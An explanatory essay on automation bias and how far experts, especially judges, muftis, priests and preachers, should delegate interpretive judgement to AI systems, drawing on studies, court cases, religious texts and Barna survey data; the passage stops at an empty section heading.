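# Automation bias and the delegation of interpretive judgement to AI in expert work

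## What automation bias is and what it means to delegate interpretation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when no alert appears, instead of looking at the other evidence. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits, and researchers now also study it in medicine, law and public administration. The advice comes from a decision aid, which is any system that gives advice or alerts to the person who formally decides. Older aids flagged a drug interaction or a drifting altitude. Experts now also ask large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in prose, what things mean. Answering such questions requires interpretive judgement, which is deciding what a text, image or case means when the evidence allows more than one reading. Delegation means letting an AI system do part or all of that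 judgement, whether by rule or by habit.

A radiologist reading a mammogram grades how suspicious it looks, and may see an AI system's grade beside the image. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI grades lowered radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience.

A judge may have to interpret a disputed clause. In Snell v. United Specialty, an insurance case before a US federal appeals court, the parties disagreed about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom (2024) checked the dictionaries, found no single criterion for what counts as landscaping, and had a clerk ask ChatGPT.

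A preacher has to explain a verse to a congregation, and a chatbot can draft the whole sermon. In *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Leo XIV (2026) urged priests to resist the temptation to use AI this way. His concern was sharing faith rather than accuracy: "To give a true homily is to share faith," he told them, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV Tells Priests Not to Use AI to Write Homilies* (2026).

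### Interpretation and calculation

A calculation, such as the interest on a late insurance payment or the date of Easter, follows a procedure that gives every competent person the same result. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the calculation. The radiologist, the judge and the preacher instead have to weigh evidence that supports more than one conclusion. The three cases differ in how people later find out who was right.

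For the mammogram, a biopsy or a scan a year or two later shows whether the patient had cancer. That usually settles whether the reading was correct, but not always, because a shadow that proves harmless may still have deserved a suspicious grade at the time.

No laboratory can test the meaning of "landscaping". Newsom wondered whether the work had to be natural, which would exclude walkways and accent lights, or aesthetic, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. The court never had to choose, because Snell had denied in his insurance application that he built recreational equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. If the court had chosen, it would have based its reading on published reasons that later courts could criticise or distinguish. A reading of a religious verse also depends on reasons, and on whether a community that lives by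 the text comes to accept it. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) describes religious exegesis as a field where disagreements are deep and closely tied to communal traditions.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguous words from vague ones. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings. For example, "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word has one meaning without a sharp boundary, since no exact height makes a person "tall". They set aside words with several senses when the context makes only one plainly correct. Newsom cites such a word, "bat", as evidence of how well language models handle context, because models easily tell the flying mammal from a baseball bat. That success is little evidence of how they handle "landscaping", where people who know the whole context still disagree.

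### Degrees of delegation

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses a common division of human information processing into four stages that automation can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In interpretive work, the analysis stage includes two rather different jobs, summarising and proposing. Counting them separately gives five degrees of delegation.

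| Degree | What the AI system does | What the person still judges |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Lists dictionaries, precedents, commentaries or earlier scans | What the sources mean, which to trust, whether any are missing |
| Summarising | Condenses the sources | Whether the summary is faithful, and which reading is best |
| Proposing a reading | Offers one or more readings with reasons | Whether any proposal survives a look at the sources |
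| Choosing a reading | Settles on one reading and applies it to the case | Whether to approve the result |
| Issuing a ruling | Gives an answer that takes effect | Nothing in the case itself |

When an AI system proposes a reading, a person still exercises judgement if they can examine the evidence behind it and do so. If the system chooses the reading, the person only approves it. Newsom's questions to ChatGPT illustrate the difference. He first asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", which gave him another definition to compare with those in dictionaries. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it can be. He concedes that asking this "ultimate question" may have been a mistake. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an Iowa school district that went further in 2023. To comply with a law against library books that depict "sex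 acts", it used ChatGPT to screen its entire catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

People can delegate a choice without noticing. A summary that leaves out the minority reading of a verse has already narrowed the choice, and a proposal that nobody examines effectively becomes the decision. The degree of delegation also affects how people behave. Automation bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action rather than supporting the analysis, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise.

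Issuing a ruling raises a further difficulty because a ruling binds people, so whoever issues it must have the standing to do so. Authority of office makes a ruling binding because of who gives it. Newsom, for example, says in a footnote that he believes the Alabama Supreme Court misread the state's statute on insurance applications, but that his own court is "stuck with that interpretation, even if erroneous". Authority of expertise rests on being likely to be right. The dictionaries had this kind of authority for Newsom, and he was free to look elsewhere when they didn't help.

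A language model can earn the authority of expertise by answering similar questions well, but accuracy alone never gives it the authority of office. Office also gives people someone to question. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains that, on an account of practical authority that builds on the philosopher Joseph Raz, accepting a lawgiver's authority makes it sensible to consider what the lawgiver intended when a directive is unclear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that institutions settle meanings through known procedures and identifiable authors, so that the losing side can appeal. If an official signs a reading that a system chose, the ruling still binds, but the person whose office gives it force has not judged the matter. Religious rulings carry the same risk. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), an evaluation of language models on Islamic legal questions, warns users to be cautious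 about delegating authority to them and notes that a wholly new question calls for *ijtihād*, reasoning from the legal sources and principles.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Mosier and colleagues, whose cockpit experiments established the effect, defined automation bias in 1998 through two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a decision aid, as when a radiologist raises a correct grade because the system's grade is higher. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a visible lump that the system left unmarked or a judge overlooks a precedent left out of the model's summary.

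An error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the automated advice was available. Jovchevski and colleagues take this to mean information that a person with the expertise the role requires could have recognised as contradictory. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction does not show automation bias if every instrument reading is consistent with it, nor does an official who has only a few seconds per case and no time to check. In interpretive work, the available evidence is often the case for another reading. Someone who accepts a system's defensible reading without considering alternatives shows the same habit, though later events may never reveal it.

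Complacency means monitoring a system less closely when it seems to work well. Researchers usually detect it when people catch fewer malfunctions than they would doing the task by hand. Romeo and Conti report that researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct, and they themselves use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is still useful because complacency concerns how closely a person monitors the aid, while automation bias concerns what the person then decides.

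Anchoring is the disproportionate influence of whatever information comes first, right or wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it together with automation bias. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate shown. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias only where wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, about 7 per cent, even though the AI improved performance overall. Anchoring is a matter of degree. An expert who would have said 30 per cent, sees 60 and settles on 45 has moved towards the AI's figure without adopting it. On average, the AI's figure weighed nearly as much in the final estimate as the expert's own earlier one. That is not obviously a fault, since Rosbach and colleagues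 cite work according to which it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice about half the weight.

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when the advice is wrong. These terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias describes a habit. A radiologist who accepts a grade without looking at the image has the habit even when the grade is correct. Researchers study under-reliance under the name "algorithm aversion" and have documented people avoiding a system after seeing it err, even when it demonstrably outperforms them.

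### Two accounts of the cause

Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate limited attention. Someone with too much to do shifts attention away from whatever a trusted system seems to be handling. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) concludes from their review that people skip independent checks especially when they are under mental load.

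The rival account, from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, is that people think no more than they must and use advice as a mental shortcut instead of searching for and weighing the evidence. This could happen even to someone with a single task and plenty of time. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, note that the bias does appear in single-task work, and that it becomes more likely the harder the system's output is to verify.

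Results on time pressure do not decide between them. The pathologists in Rosbach's study did not abandon correct estimates more often under time pressure, but they relied more on the AI and their errors were larger. Other experiments have found that time pressure increases reliance in some tasks and reduces it in others.

Trust complicates the contrast further, because Parasuraman and Manzey also traced both phenomena to excessive trust in the system. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that a belief in the superiority of computers predicted commission errors only weakly. In their earlier work, where the contrary data were easy to see, the same belief had strongly predicted compliance. Trust therefore seems to matter most when the evidence is easy to see, and effort when it is laborious to find, as much legal and theological evidence is.

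Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person acts on a system's advice, or on the absence of advice, without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person knows of that evidence and follows the advice anyway. Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation. In simple scenarios, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed it.

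They cite the pathologists' 38 reversals as an example of the strong form, but this example is weaker than they suggest. The experts had given their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, so the experiment does not show that they had a contrary judgement in mind when they gave way. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides clearer evidence, though it did not involve professional work. Players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Of those who thought it very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice from a human expert made no significant difference.

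One objection is that someone unsure of their own view may not be biased in deferring to a system that is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's reliability warrants, however confident the user feels. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant with an irregular income creditworthy but defers to the system's high-risk score, despite knowing that the system has seen few such applicants. Their answer is convincing in this case because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the score. The objection keeps some force when a user has no such reason, and Rosbach and colleagues did find that experts with more experience and more confidence in their own estimates depended less on the AI.

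Jovchevski and colleagues use "deference" to mean treating a judgement as more credible simply because of where it comes from, and their moral case against strong automation bias depends on it. Changing one's mind after hearing advice is not in itself deference. For example, a judge who follows up a usage that ChatGPT mentioned, finds it in print and revises his reading has responded to a reason.

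### Why errors in fluent prose are hard to see

According to Newsom, a language model creates a statistical map of how people use words. It learns from an enormous amount of text which words are likely to precede or follow others, and uses this to make predictions. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks and let it work through intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to these later techniques. It also calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged", because a system may excel at a difficult task and fail at a simpler one.

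The prose gives little sign of this unevenness. An alarm or risk score covers one narrow task, and its users can learn over time where it fails. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* distinguishes a language model's advice by its fluent explanations, which make it more credible, and its range across many subjects. A lawyer who has had good answers on contract law therefore knows little about how well the same model will answer questions on canon law, where it will sound just as confident. A fabricated citation, a reference, quotation or ruling that a language model invents and presents as real, looks like a genuine one.

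Training makes matters worse, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, because it pushes models towards a single confident interpretation and penalises hedging. They suggest, more tentatively, that people treat a colleague's opinion as material for their own thinking but often take a model's polished answer as final. When the question is about meaning, the answer may leave out alternative readings without stating anything false. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared how five models applied 56 rules. Most leaned towards a broad reading when they were not told how to interpret the rules, and the models' judgements diverged on a significant number of rules. A person who consults only one of those models gets one competently argued reading, with no sign that another model would have read the rule differently.

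## Deciding which interpretations must stay with people, with theology as the main case

When two models produce different interpretations of the same rule and neither is plainly wrong, someone has to choose between them. Religious communities have argued for centuries about who should have that authority. Judges get their power to interpret statutes from a constitution and few ever have to defend it, but theologians and religious jurists have had to defend theirs, often against each other, so their premises are explicit.

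The four main reasons given for keeping interpretation with people concern office, accountability, understanding and formation. The argument from office is that only certain people can give a reading that binds others. The argument from accountability is that someone must answer for a reading and its effects. The argument from understanding is that an interpreter has to grasp the text, or live by it, and the argument from formation is that the work of interpreting shapes the person who does it. Religious documents on AI usually don't separate these arguments, although they rule out different things. For example, the argument from office gives no reason to object to a layman asking a chatbot about the Book of Job, but the argument from formation might.

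### Office: who can give a binding reading

The Catholic version is the most direct. Section 10 of *Dei Verbum*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 constitution on revelation, reserves the authentic (meaning authoritative) interpretation of God's word to the Church's living teaching office, which consists of the pope and the bishops in communion with him. It adds that this office serves the word of God and does not stand above it. The reasoning needs three premises: a text open to several readings cannot settle disputes about itself, Christ gave the apostles and their successors the task of settling them, and nobody else holds that commission. An AI system does not hold it, and neither does a New Testament scholar who is not a bishop, however expert. The argument does not depend on what machines can do, so improvements in AI do not weaken it.

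The Babylonian Talmud supports a similar conclusion through a different argument. In Bava Metzia 59b, the rabbis dispute whether an oven cut into rings, with sand between them, can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says it cannot, and the majority say it can. When his arguments fail to persuade them, he calls for signs. A carob tree uproots itself, a stream runs backwards, the walls of the study house begin to lean, and a heavenly voice declares that the law always agrees with Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua answers with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah, a later sage, explains that God already gave the Torah at Sinai, and that the Torah requires judges to follow the majority.

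Nobody in the story doubts that the voice is genuine. The rabbis assume that a reading becomes law only when qualified scholars argue over it and decide, so even perfect information from outside that procedure cannot settle the law. By the same reasoning, a system that correctly predicted every majority would have no vote. The story does not simply celebrate majorities, though, since the sages then ban Eliezer, and the Talmud tells of the blighted crops and the death that followed.

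Protestants have the least reason to accept the argument. Sijuwade, in *On the Interpretation of Scripture*, sums up Luther and Calvin as holding that the Bible is clear in its meaning and accessible to all believers. The Westminster Confession, drafted in the 1640s, is more cautious. It grants that some passages are obscure, but holds that unlearned readers can understand whatever salvation requires if they make "due use of the ordinary means", such as preaching and prayer. It adds that church councils may err and that believers should treat them as a help, not as the rule of faith. A Protestant could say much the same of a language model. But the model is not a member of a church. Protestants read within a church whose members test one another's interpretations, and each believer has a duty to read that nobody else can perform for them.

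In Islam the central figure is the mufti, a scholar qualified to give a fatwa, which is an answer to a question about Islamic law. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, an explainer from the Malaysian university UMK, notes that a fatwa is not legally binding. The mufti's authority therefore lies somewhere between office and expertise. People may ignore the answer, but only a qualified person's answer counts as a fatwa. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Farhan (2025), a Jordanian mufti giving his own opinion, takes the qualifications from the thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi. A mufti must be a Muslim who is answerable for his acts under God's law, trustworthy, free of disgraceful conduct and sound in reasoning. An AI system might one day manage the reasoning, but it is not answerable for anything and, as Farhan remarks, is not alive.

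Official bodies have taken the same position. Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026) reports that an international meeting of fatwa boards in Istanbul declared in November 2026 that people should not regard AI applications as a fatwa authority. Shorouk News' *أمين الأعلى للشئون الإسلامية* (2026) reports that the head of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs said much the same a week later. This position still allows considerable use of AI. In Al-Ahram Weekly's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), Egypt's Grand Mufti hoped to integrate AI into issuing fatwas, and Farhan lets a mufti use it for drafting and for finding similar cases, as he would a reference book.

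The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is broader and vaguer. The academy, a council of jurists within the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, ruled that AI is permissible on six conditions, including a lawful purpose, no insult to religion, and honesty, documentation and transparency in use. The conditions do not mention fatwas or review by scholars. In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, al-Sharif (2026) explicitly demands that scholars vet what AI produces.

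The argument from office covers less than its defenders sometimes suggest, because most interpretation binds nobody. A Catholic preparing for a Bible study group, or a Muslim comparing commentaries on a sura, is not exercising or usurping an office. Where an office-holder is required, the requirement is also easy to satisfy. Theological advisers drafted much of what the bishops approved at the Second Vatican Council, and the texts have authority because the bishops approved them. If approval is enough, a bishop could approve an AI's draft without reading it, and a different argument is needed to explain what would be wrong with that.

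### Accountability: who answers for the reading

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, starts from the premise that only a human being is a moral agent, someone who chooses freely and accepts the consequences. It concludes that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) writes that this responsibility requires somebody identifiable to account for a decision, justify it, monitor it and, when necessary, challenge it and repair the harm. He warns that when an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody answers for the judgement, exclusion looks neutral and people find it hard to object.

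A reading of a religious text can do this kind of harm. A fatwa on divorce may tell a woman whether she is still married. Farhan singles out divorce as a subject where error is unacceptable, and he says AI has already failed on it in practice. He also notes that a mufti sometimes has good reason not to answer, and he thinks no machine can judge when that is the case.

Al-Sharif turns the principle into rules for muftis. The mufti bears full religious responsibility and may not delegate the issuing of a fatwa or pass on a ruling without understanding its context and impact. He must review every output critically, keep to his institution's approved method, and tell the questioner that the fatwa is the product of human reasoning. In major new cases, where no earlier ruling fits, he should use AI only to understand the facts. These rules rest on the view that a fatwa applies a general ruling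 to one person's circumstances, and that an answer that is correct in general can be wrong for the person who asked.

One objection to keeping interpretation with people is that they also err and are partial. Many white ministers in the American South found a defence of slavery in scripture, though all of them were accountable to their churches. The Southern Baptist Convention, which broke away in 1845 so that slaveholders could serve as missionaries, did not apologise for its part until 1995. That delay of 150 years is poor evidence that accountability leads to the truth. But the case for human interpreters requires only that there be someone to argue with, who can change their mind and whom the community can remove, as there eventually was in the Baptist case.

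A bias in a popular model also reaches everyone who uses it, usually far more people than would consult a single biased mufti. Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) note in *IslamicLegalBench* that collections of fatwas from a single source may create a "legal monoculture" in the systems that learn from them, erasing the diversity of Islamic law. Leo XIV makes a related point about systems whose apparent objectivity hides their makers' cultural assumptions. However, a researcher can measure a model's slant by putting the same thousand questions to it, which would be impractical with a mufti.

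Accountability permits any amount of help from AI, as long as the person who signs the interpretation can explain it and defend it against a rival reading. Otherwise, that person is accepting blame for a conclusion they cannot justify.

### Understanding: whether the interpreter must grasp or live the text

*Antiqua et Nova* separates the ability to perform tasks from the ability to think, which it explains using Thomas Aquinas's distinction between *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus*, the inward grasp of a truth. Human intelligence combines the two, and it develops through bodily experience and relationships that AI does not have. Leo XIV concludes that AI systems do not understand what they produce, because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

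Elden (2026), in *Epistemic Automation and the Deformation of the Human*, argues that fluent speech has usually been a fair sign of understanding among people. If a language model can be fluent without understanding, listeners can no longer rely on that sign, and they may come to believe that understanding was never more than fluency.

The worry about people ruling on law without understanding it is older than computers. The Talmud (Sotah 22a) says that the reciters, men who memorised the oral teachings word for word, ruin the world by ruling directly from those teachings. The medieval commentator Rashi explains that they did not know the reasons behind them. Al-Sharif objects to AI in almost the same terms, writing that it works within the data people feed it without grasping the purposes of the law or distinguishing weaker opinions from stronger ones.

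People can test whether a system can tell a weaker opinion from a stronger one, and the answer may change with the next model. Leo XIV warns that any statement about AI risks going out of date quickly. He also concedes that the internal representations and processes of these systems remain unknown, one section before he states that they do not understand. These statements are consistent only if understanding requires a life with a body, relationships and a conscience, since then no discovery about the internals would matter. On that definition he is probably right about current systems. But a critic can fairly ask why anyone needs a body to parse a Greek verb, or to notice that Paul uses a word differently in two letters. If understanding means drawing the right inferences and seeing how the answer would change with the facts, performance is evidence of it. The argument from understanding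 depends on which definition is right, and philosophers have not settled that.

Some writers hold that an interpreter needs faith as well as understanding. Farhan holds that a mufti who fears God receives divine help in his rulings, and asks how such inspiration could descend on a lifeless machine. Pentecostals hold that the Holy Spirit inspired the text and also illuminates the reader. Outsiders cannot test these premises, though believers have reason to take them seriously. But churches have long relied on dictionaries and critical editions by scholars who did not share their faith, so faith cannot be necessary for every part of the work.

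Kutty (2025), answering a reader's question at the website About Islam, appeals to something easier to check, the chain of transmission (*isnad*) through which reliable scholars have handed down Islamic knowledge from the Prophet. He argues that this chain makes the knowledge authentic, and therefore tells readers to compare AI-generated rulings with reputable Islamic sources. A model that cited its sources correctly would partly meet his concern, but it would not be a link in the chain, because each link is a person who learned from a teacher and vouches for what they pass on.

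The appeal to faith is strongest for the homily. Leo XIV told Rome's clergy that people want to see the priest's own faith, his experience of having known and loved Christ, in a form that fits the parish where he works. A homily like this is testimony, so only someone who has had that experience can give it.

Yet the Christian tradition has tolerated borrowed sermons. In the last book of *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine allowed preachers who speak well but compose badly to memorise and deliver a more eloquent writer's sermons. The Church of England issued a *Book of Homilies* in 1547 for clergy to read aloud, partly because many of them were not fit to write their own. Believers wrote those sermons, but the preacher was not describing his own experience. He could still mean what he read, and a priest could likewise mean what he reads from a machine's draft. The objection to borrowing is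 stronger when a priest passes off a draft as his own reflection, or when the text could have been given to any parish.

### Formation: what the work does to the interpreter

Elden is mainly concerned with what happens to people who hand their judgement over to machines. He thinks theologians should be asking about this, and that they have spent too long on whether a machine could think or bear the image of God. He calls the process epistemic automation, the systematic transfer to computers of the work of producing, checking and applying knowledge. He argues that AI takes over the interpreting, whereas a pen or a calculator extends what people can do and leaves the interpreting to them.

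Elden expects three kinds of damage. People shift their attention from the text to the system's account of it. Responsibility spreads between people and machines until it is unclear who holds it. People also lose receptivity, an openness to truth that they acquire through reading scripture, spiritual discipline and discernment with others. He calls these changes deformations in a theological sense. Christians hold that the human mind is made for truth and for God, and in his view a habit that weakens this orientation damages the person even if every answer is correct.

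His example is the sermon. Wrestling with a passage, consulting the tradition and working out what it means for a congregation form the preacher as well as the sermon. A preacher who relies heavily on generated text may deliver a well-built, effective sermon, but has moved "from participation to curation".

Delegating a sermon to AI can take very little effort. Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, told Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) that in a busy week she gave ChatGPT the Bible reading and a few blog posts she admired, and had a 900-word sermon in under 30 seconds. She compared the weekly sermon to a small research paper. The same report cites a 2024 poll in which 12 per cent of senior Protestant clergy were comfortable using AI to write sermons and 43 per cent saw merit in it for preparation and research.

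Leo XIV gave Rome's priests a simpler version of the argument, comparing the brain to a muscle that dies without use. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) raises the same worry about delegating calculation, reasoning and translation. The commission, which advises the Vatican's doctrinal office, sees a greater danger that people will stop asking some kinds of questions. If they come to count as knowledge only what AI can process, questions of meaning, ethics and theology may start to look like matters of taste. AI would then in effect determine what people may know, even with no formal prohibition.

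The credibility of this argument depends partly on evidence about whether unused skills fade. Researchers have gathered that evidence mainly in other professions, and Elden adds none of his own. His claim that a delegated capacity "atrophies, transforms, or is redefined" is so broad that almost any outcome would confirm it. His practical suggestions are more convincing. He recommends that students engage with the material before using AI, that people write their own justification alongside any AI output, and that communities review doctrinal and pastoral decisions together.

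The argument also needs a way to tell formative work from drudgery. In the 1230s Dominican friars in Paris under Hugh of Saint-Cher compiled a concordance of the Latin Bible, an index of its words and where they occur. It spared preachers much searching and memorising, though that work had been formative too. Few people now think it ruined preaching. A seminarian learning Hebrew probably has to do parsing that a professor can safely hand over, so the right amount of delegation differs between people and changes over a career.

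### AI as a "hermeneutical partner"

Marisi, Hartanto and Panjaitan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence sebagai Hermeneutical Partner*, try to define exactly where delegation to AI should stop. They teach at a theological college in Batam, Indonesia, and write for Pentecostal churches. They call AI a "hermeneutical partner" (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation), a role between interpreter and passive tool. In their view, AI cannot be an interpreter of the Bible because it has no spiritual awareness, experience of faith or capacity for discernment, but it is more than a passive tool because it actively processes data and synthesises what scholars have written.

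Their scheme has five components: scripture as the norm, the illumination of the Holy Spirit, the church community that tests readings, AI as analyst, and a human interpreter who bears final responsibility. Work begins with the biblical text. The AI system then analyses the language, compares manuscripts and commentaries, and traces links between passages, but it has no part in authorising a meaning. The interpreter does the exegesis, the close explanation of the text, which the community then validates and the Spirit illuminates. Finally, the interpreter combines the results into a theological reading.

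Al-Sharif divides the work of muftis in a similar way. He lets AI gather scholars' opinions, index the evidence and archive earlier fatwas, and keeps the ruling for the jurist. But he also lets AI help define the point of contention in recurring cases, which is already interpretation, because the framing of a dispute limits how others can resolve it. Marisi and colleagues have the same difficulty with comparing commentaries, because someone has to decide which ones are worth comparing and what counts as a disagreement between them.

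Defenders of AI can answer that older tools also shaped what readers saw. An English concordance groups verses by the English word, so a reader who follows "love" through the end of John's Gospel will not see that the Greek switches between two verbs. Databases rank some results first and leave others on page nine. These examples show that reading was mediated long before AI, but they are less reassuring about AI itself. A concordance distorts in a fixed way that users can learn, whereas a language model's selection may change with the wording of the question.

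The order of the steps is also a problem. Marisi and colleagues put the machine's analysis before the interpreter's exegesis, while Elden wants people to engage with the text first. The pathologists in Rosbach's study moved towards the AI's estimate even after making their own, and an exegete who starts from the machine's comparison has no earlier reading to rely on. Elden's order therefore looks safer, though the two still need to be tested in a seminary. Marisi and colleagues worked from published literature and leave practical trials to later research.

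### If the AI were always accurate

Imagining a system that never makes a mistake separates the arguments that depend on error from those that don't. In Islamic law, it is not obvious what such a system would be. Elmahjub and colleagues explain that schools of law apply different methods to the same texts and reach different but valid rulings, so they test reasoning within each school rather than against a single correct answer. A perfect system could report what every school holds, but it could not settle which school a questioner should live by, because that is not a question of accuracy.

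The heavenly voice in Bava Metzia corresponds to a perfect AI system, and the rabbis overruled it. The argument from office still holds against such a system wherever a commission or a procedure makes a reading binding. It is weaker if the office rests on reliability. Sijuwade defends the Catholic Church's authority over scripture using the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of epistemic authority. On her account, a person is justified in believing what an authority believes if they conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to give them the truth than working it out themselves. On that account alone, an infallible machine would have as good a claim as the Church. Sijuwade also gives reasons for thinking that God entrusted interpretation to the Church, and his case would then have to rest on those.

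Some accountability would still be needed even if the system made no mistakes. Nobody would have to correct errors or compensate people for them, but a church court that refused someone an annulment would still owe that person reasons, especially if it had to choose between defensible readings.

If an AI system interpreted a text correctly without understanding it, that would refute the claim that an interpreter must understand a text to get it right, but not the claim that a preacher must believe what he preaches.

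The argument from formation comes out strongest. As long as systems make mistakes, people have a practical reason to stay competent, because they need to catch those mistakes. A perfect system would remove that reason, and a community could then have all the right readings without a single member able to produce one. Whether this would be a loss depends on what interpretation is for. Elden thinks that knowing God's word changes the knower, so for him it would be a disaster. A patient wants the right diagnosis and cares little whether making it changes the radiologist, so in medicine the argument from formation would give little reason to keep interpretation with people if the system were perfect. In law, the argument from office would still apply to a judge in Newsom's position.

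Real systems do make mistakes, so all four arguments bear on decisions now. They put the limit on delegation in different places.

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Letting AI issue a ruling in the community's name | Everything before the ruling, and all private study |
| Accountability | Adopting a reading that no responsible person can justify | Any help whose result a person can explain and defend |
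| Understanding or faith | AI as a witness, as in a homily; on stricter views, AI as a proposer of readings | Linguistic, historical and comparative work |
| Formation | Delegating any step the person still needs to practise, even summarising | Steps that teach this person little |

### What pastors and churchgoers want

The worry that American Christians report most often is that AI will misinterpret scripture. *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation*, published in 2026 by the US polling firm Barna, found this concern among 94 per cent of pastors, 83 per cent of practising Christians and 74 per cent of all adults. Barna's other reporting on faith and AI that year found that fewer pastors, 63 per cent, worried that AI would replace pastors or spiritual leaders.

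The scripture figures come from online surveys of 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 US Protestant pastors in December 2025, both with quotas to make the samples representative. The clergy sample did not include Catholic priests, and Barna does not say how many practising Christians were surveyed. Its stated margins of error, 2.0 percentage points for adults and 2.8 for pastors, are narrower than the roughly 2.5 and 4.7 that random samples of those sizes would usually have. The largest differences between pastors and practising Christians are too wide for this discrepancy to matter.

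Despite their concern, only 5 per cent of pastors said that AI should not answer questions about contested passages. Barna also asked what AI should do where interpretations differ, and Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* gives the fuller figures.

| Where interpretations differ, AI should | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main interpretations without choosing | 60% | 26% |
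| Say which interpretation is best or correct | 10% | 26% |
| Present only the most widely accepted one | 5% | 20% |
| Not interpret the passage | 9% | 19% |

Most pastors would thus let AI propose readings but not choose between them. When asked how AI should handle uncertainty, 32 per cent of pastors wanted it to cite the scholarly disagreement, while practising Christians' second choice, at 21 per cent, was a caveat or disclaimer. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, says the groups differ because pastors test an interpretation against several commentaries before they teach it, and a citation prompts the reader to do the same. Pastors have been through the formation that Elden describes, and they seem to want it for others. Their congregations are more divided, and about as many people want an answer as want the options.

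Some people already treat AI as an authority, whatever its formal standing. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that one in three US adults, and 39 per cent of Gen Z, consider AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's. The International Theological Commission observes that believers of various religions often trust search engines so indiscriminately that human mediators come to seem unnecessary. When this happens, a teaching office or a fatwa board keeps its authority, but fewer people bring it their questions.

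## Deciding what AI may open to more readers

Many people who ask a chatbot about scripture have nobody better to ask. Most Muslims do not speak Arabic, few Christians read Greek or Hebrew, and the best commentaries are expensive or available only in university libraries. A scholar with time to answer questions is even harder to find. An AI system lowers all three barriers because it can translate, draw on more books than any household could own, and answer follow-up questions at any hour for little or no money.

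The strongest argument for using AI to open the interpretation of religious texts to more readers is fairness. Interpretation takes schooling, money and free time, so communities have mostly left it to the people who had them. If God addressed a text to everyone, as many believers hold, that arrangement needs a defence. Refusing people an imperfect tool also doesn't give them a good teacher. A farmer who lives a day's travel from the nearest seminary and may not use AI will ask a neighbour or no one.

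Church leaders have made parts of this argument. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) quotes a 2024 speech to the G7 in which Pope Francis counted "a democratization of access to knowledge" among AI's possible benefits. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard built the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, goes further. In an interview, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), he compares AI to the printing press and calls using it to reach people a moral and spiritual obligation. He argues that a ban would only push people towards private accounts that nobody in the Church can see. Sanders has a product to promote, and Longbeard has long sponsored Crux, which published the interview, but neither fact makes his point about bans wrong.

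### Four kinds of access

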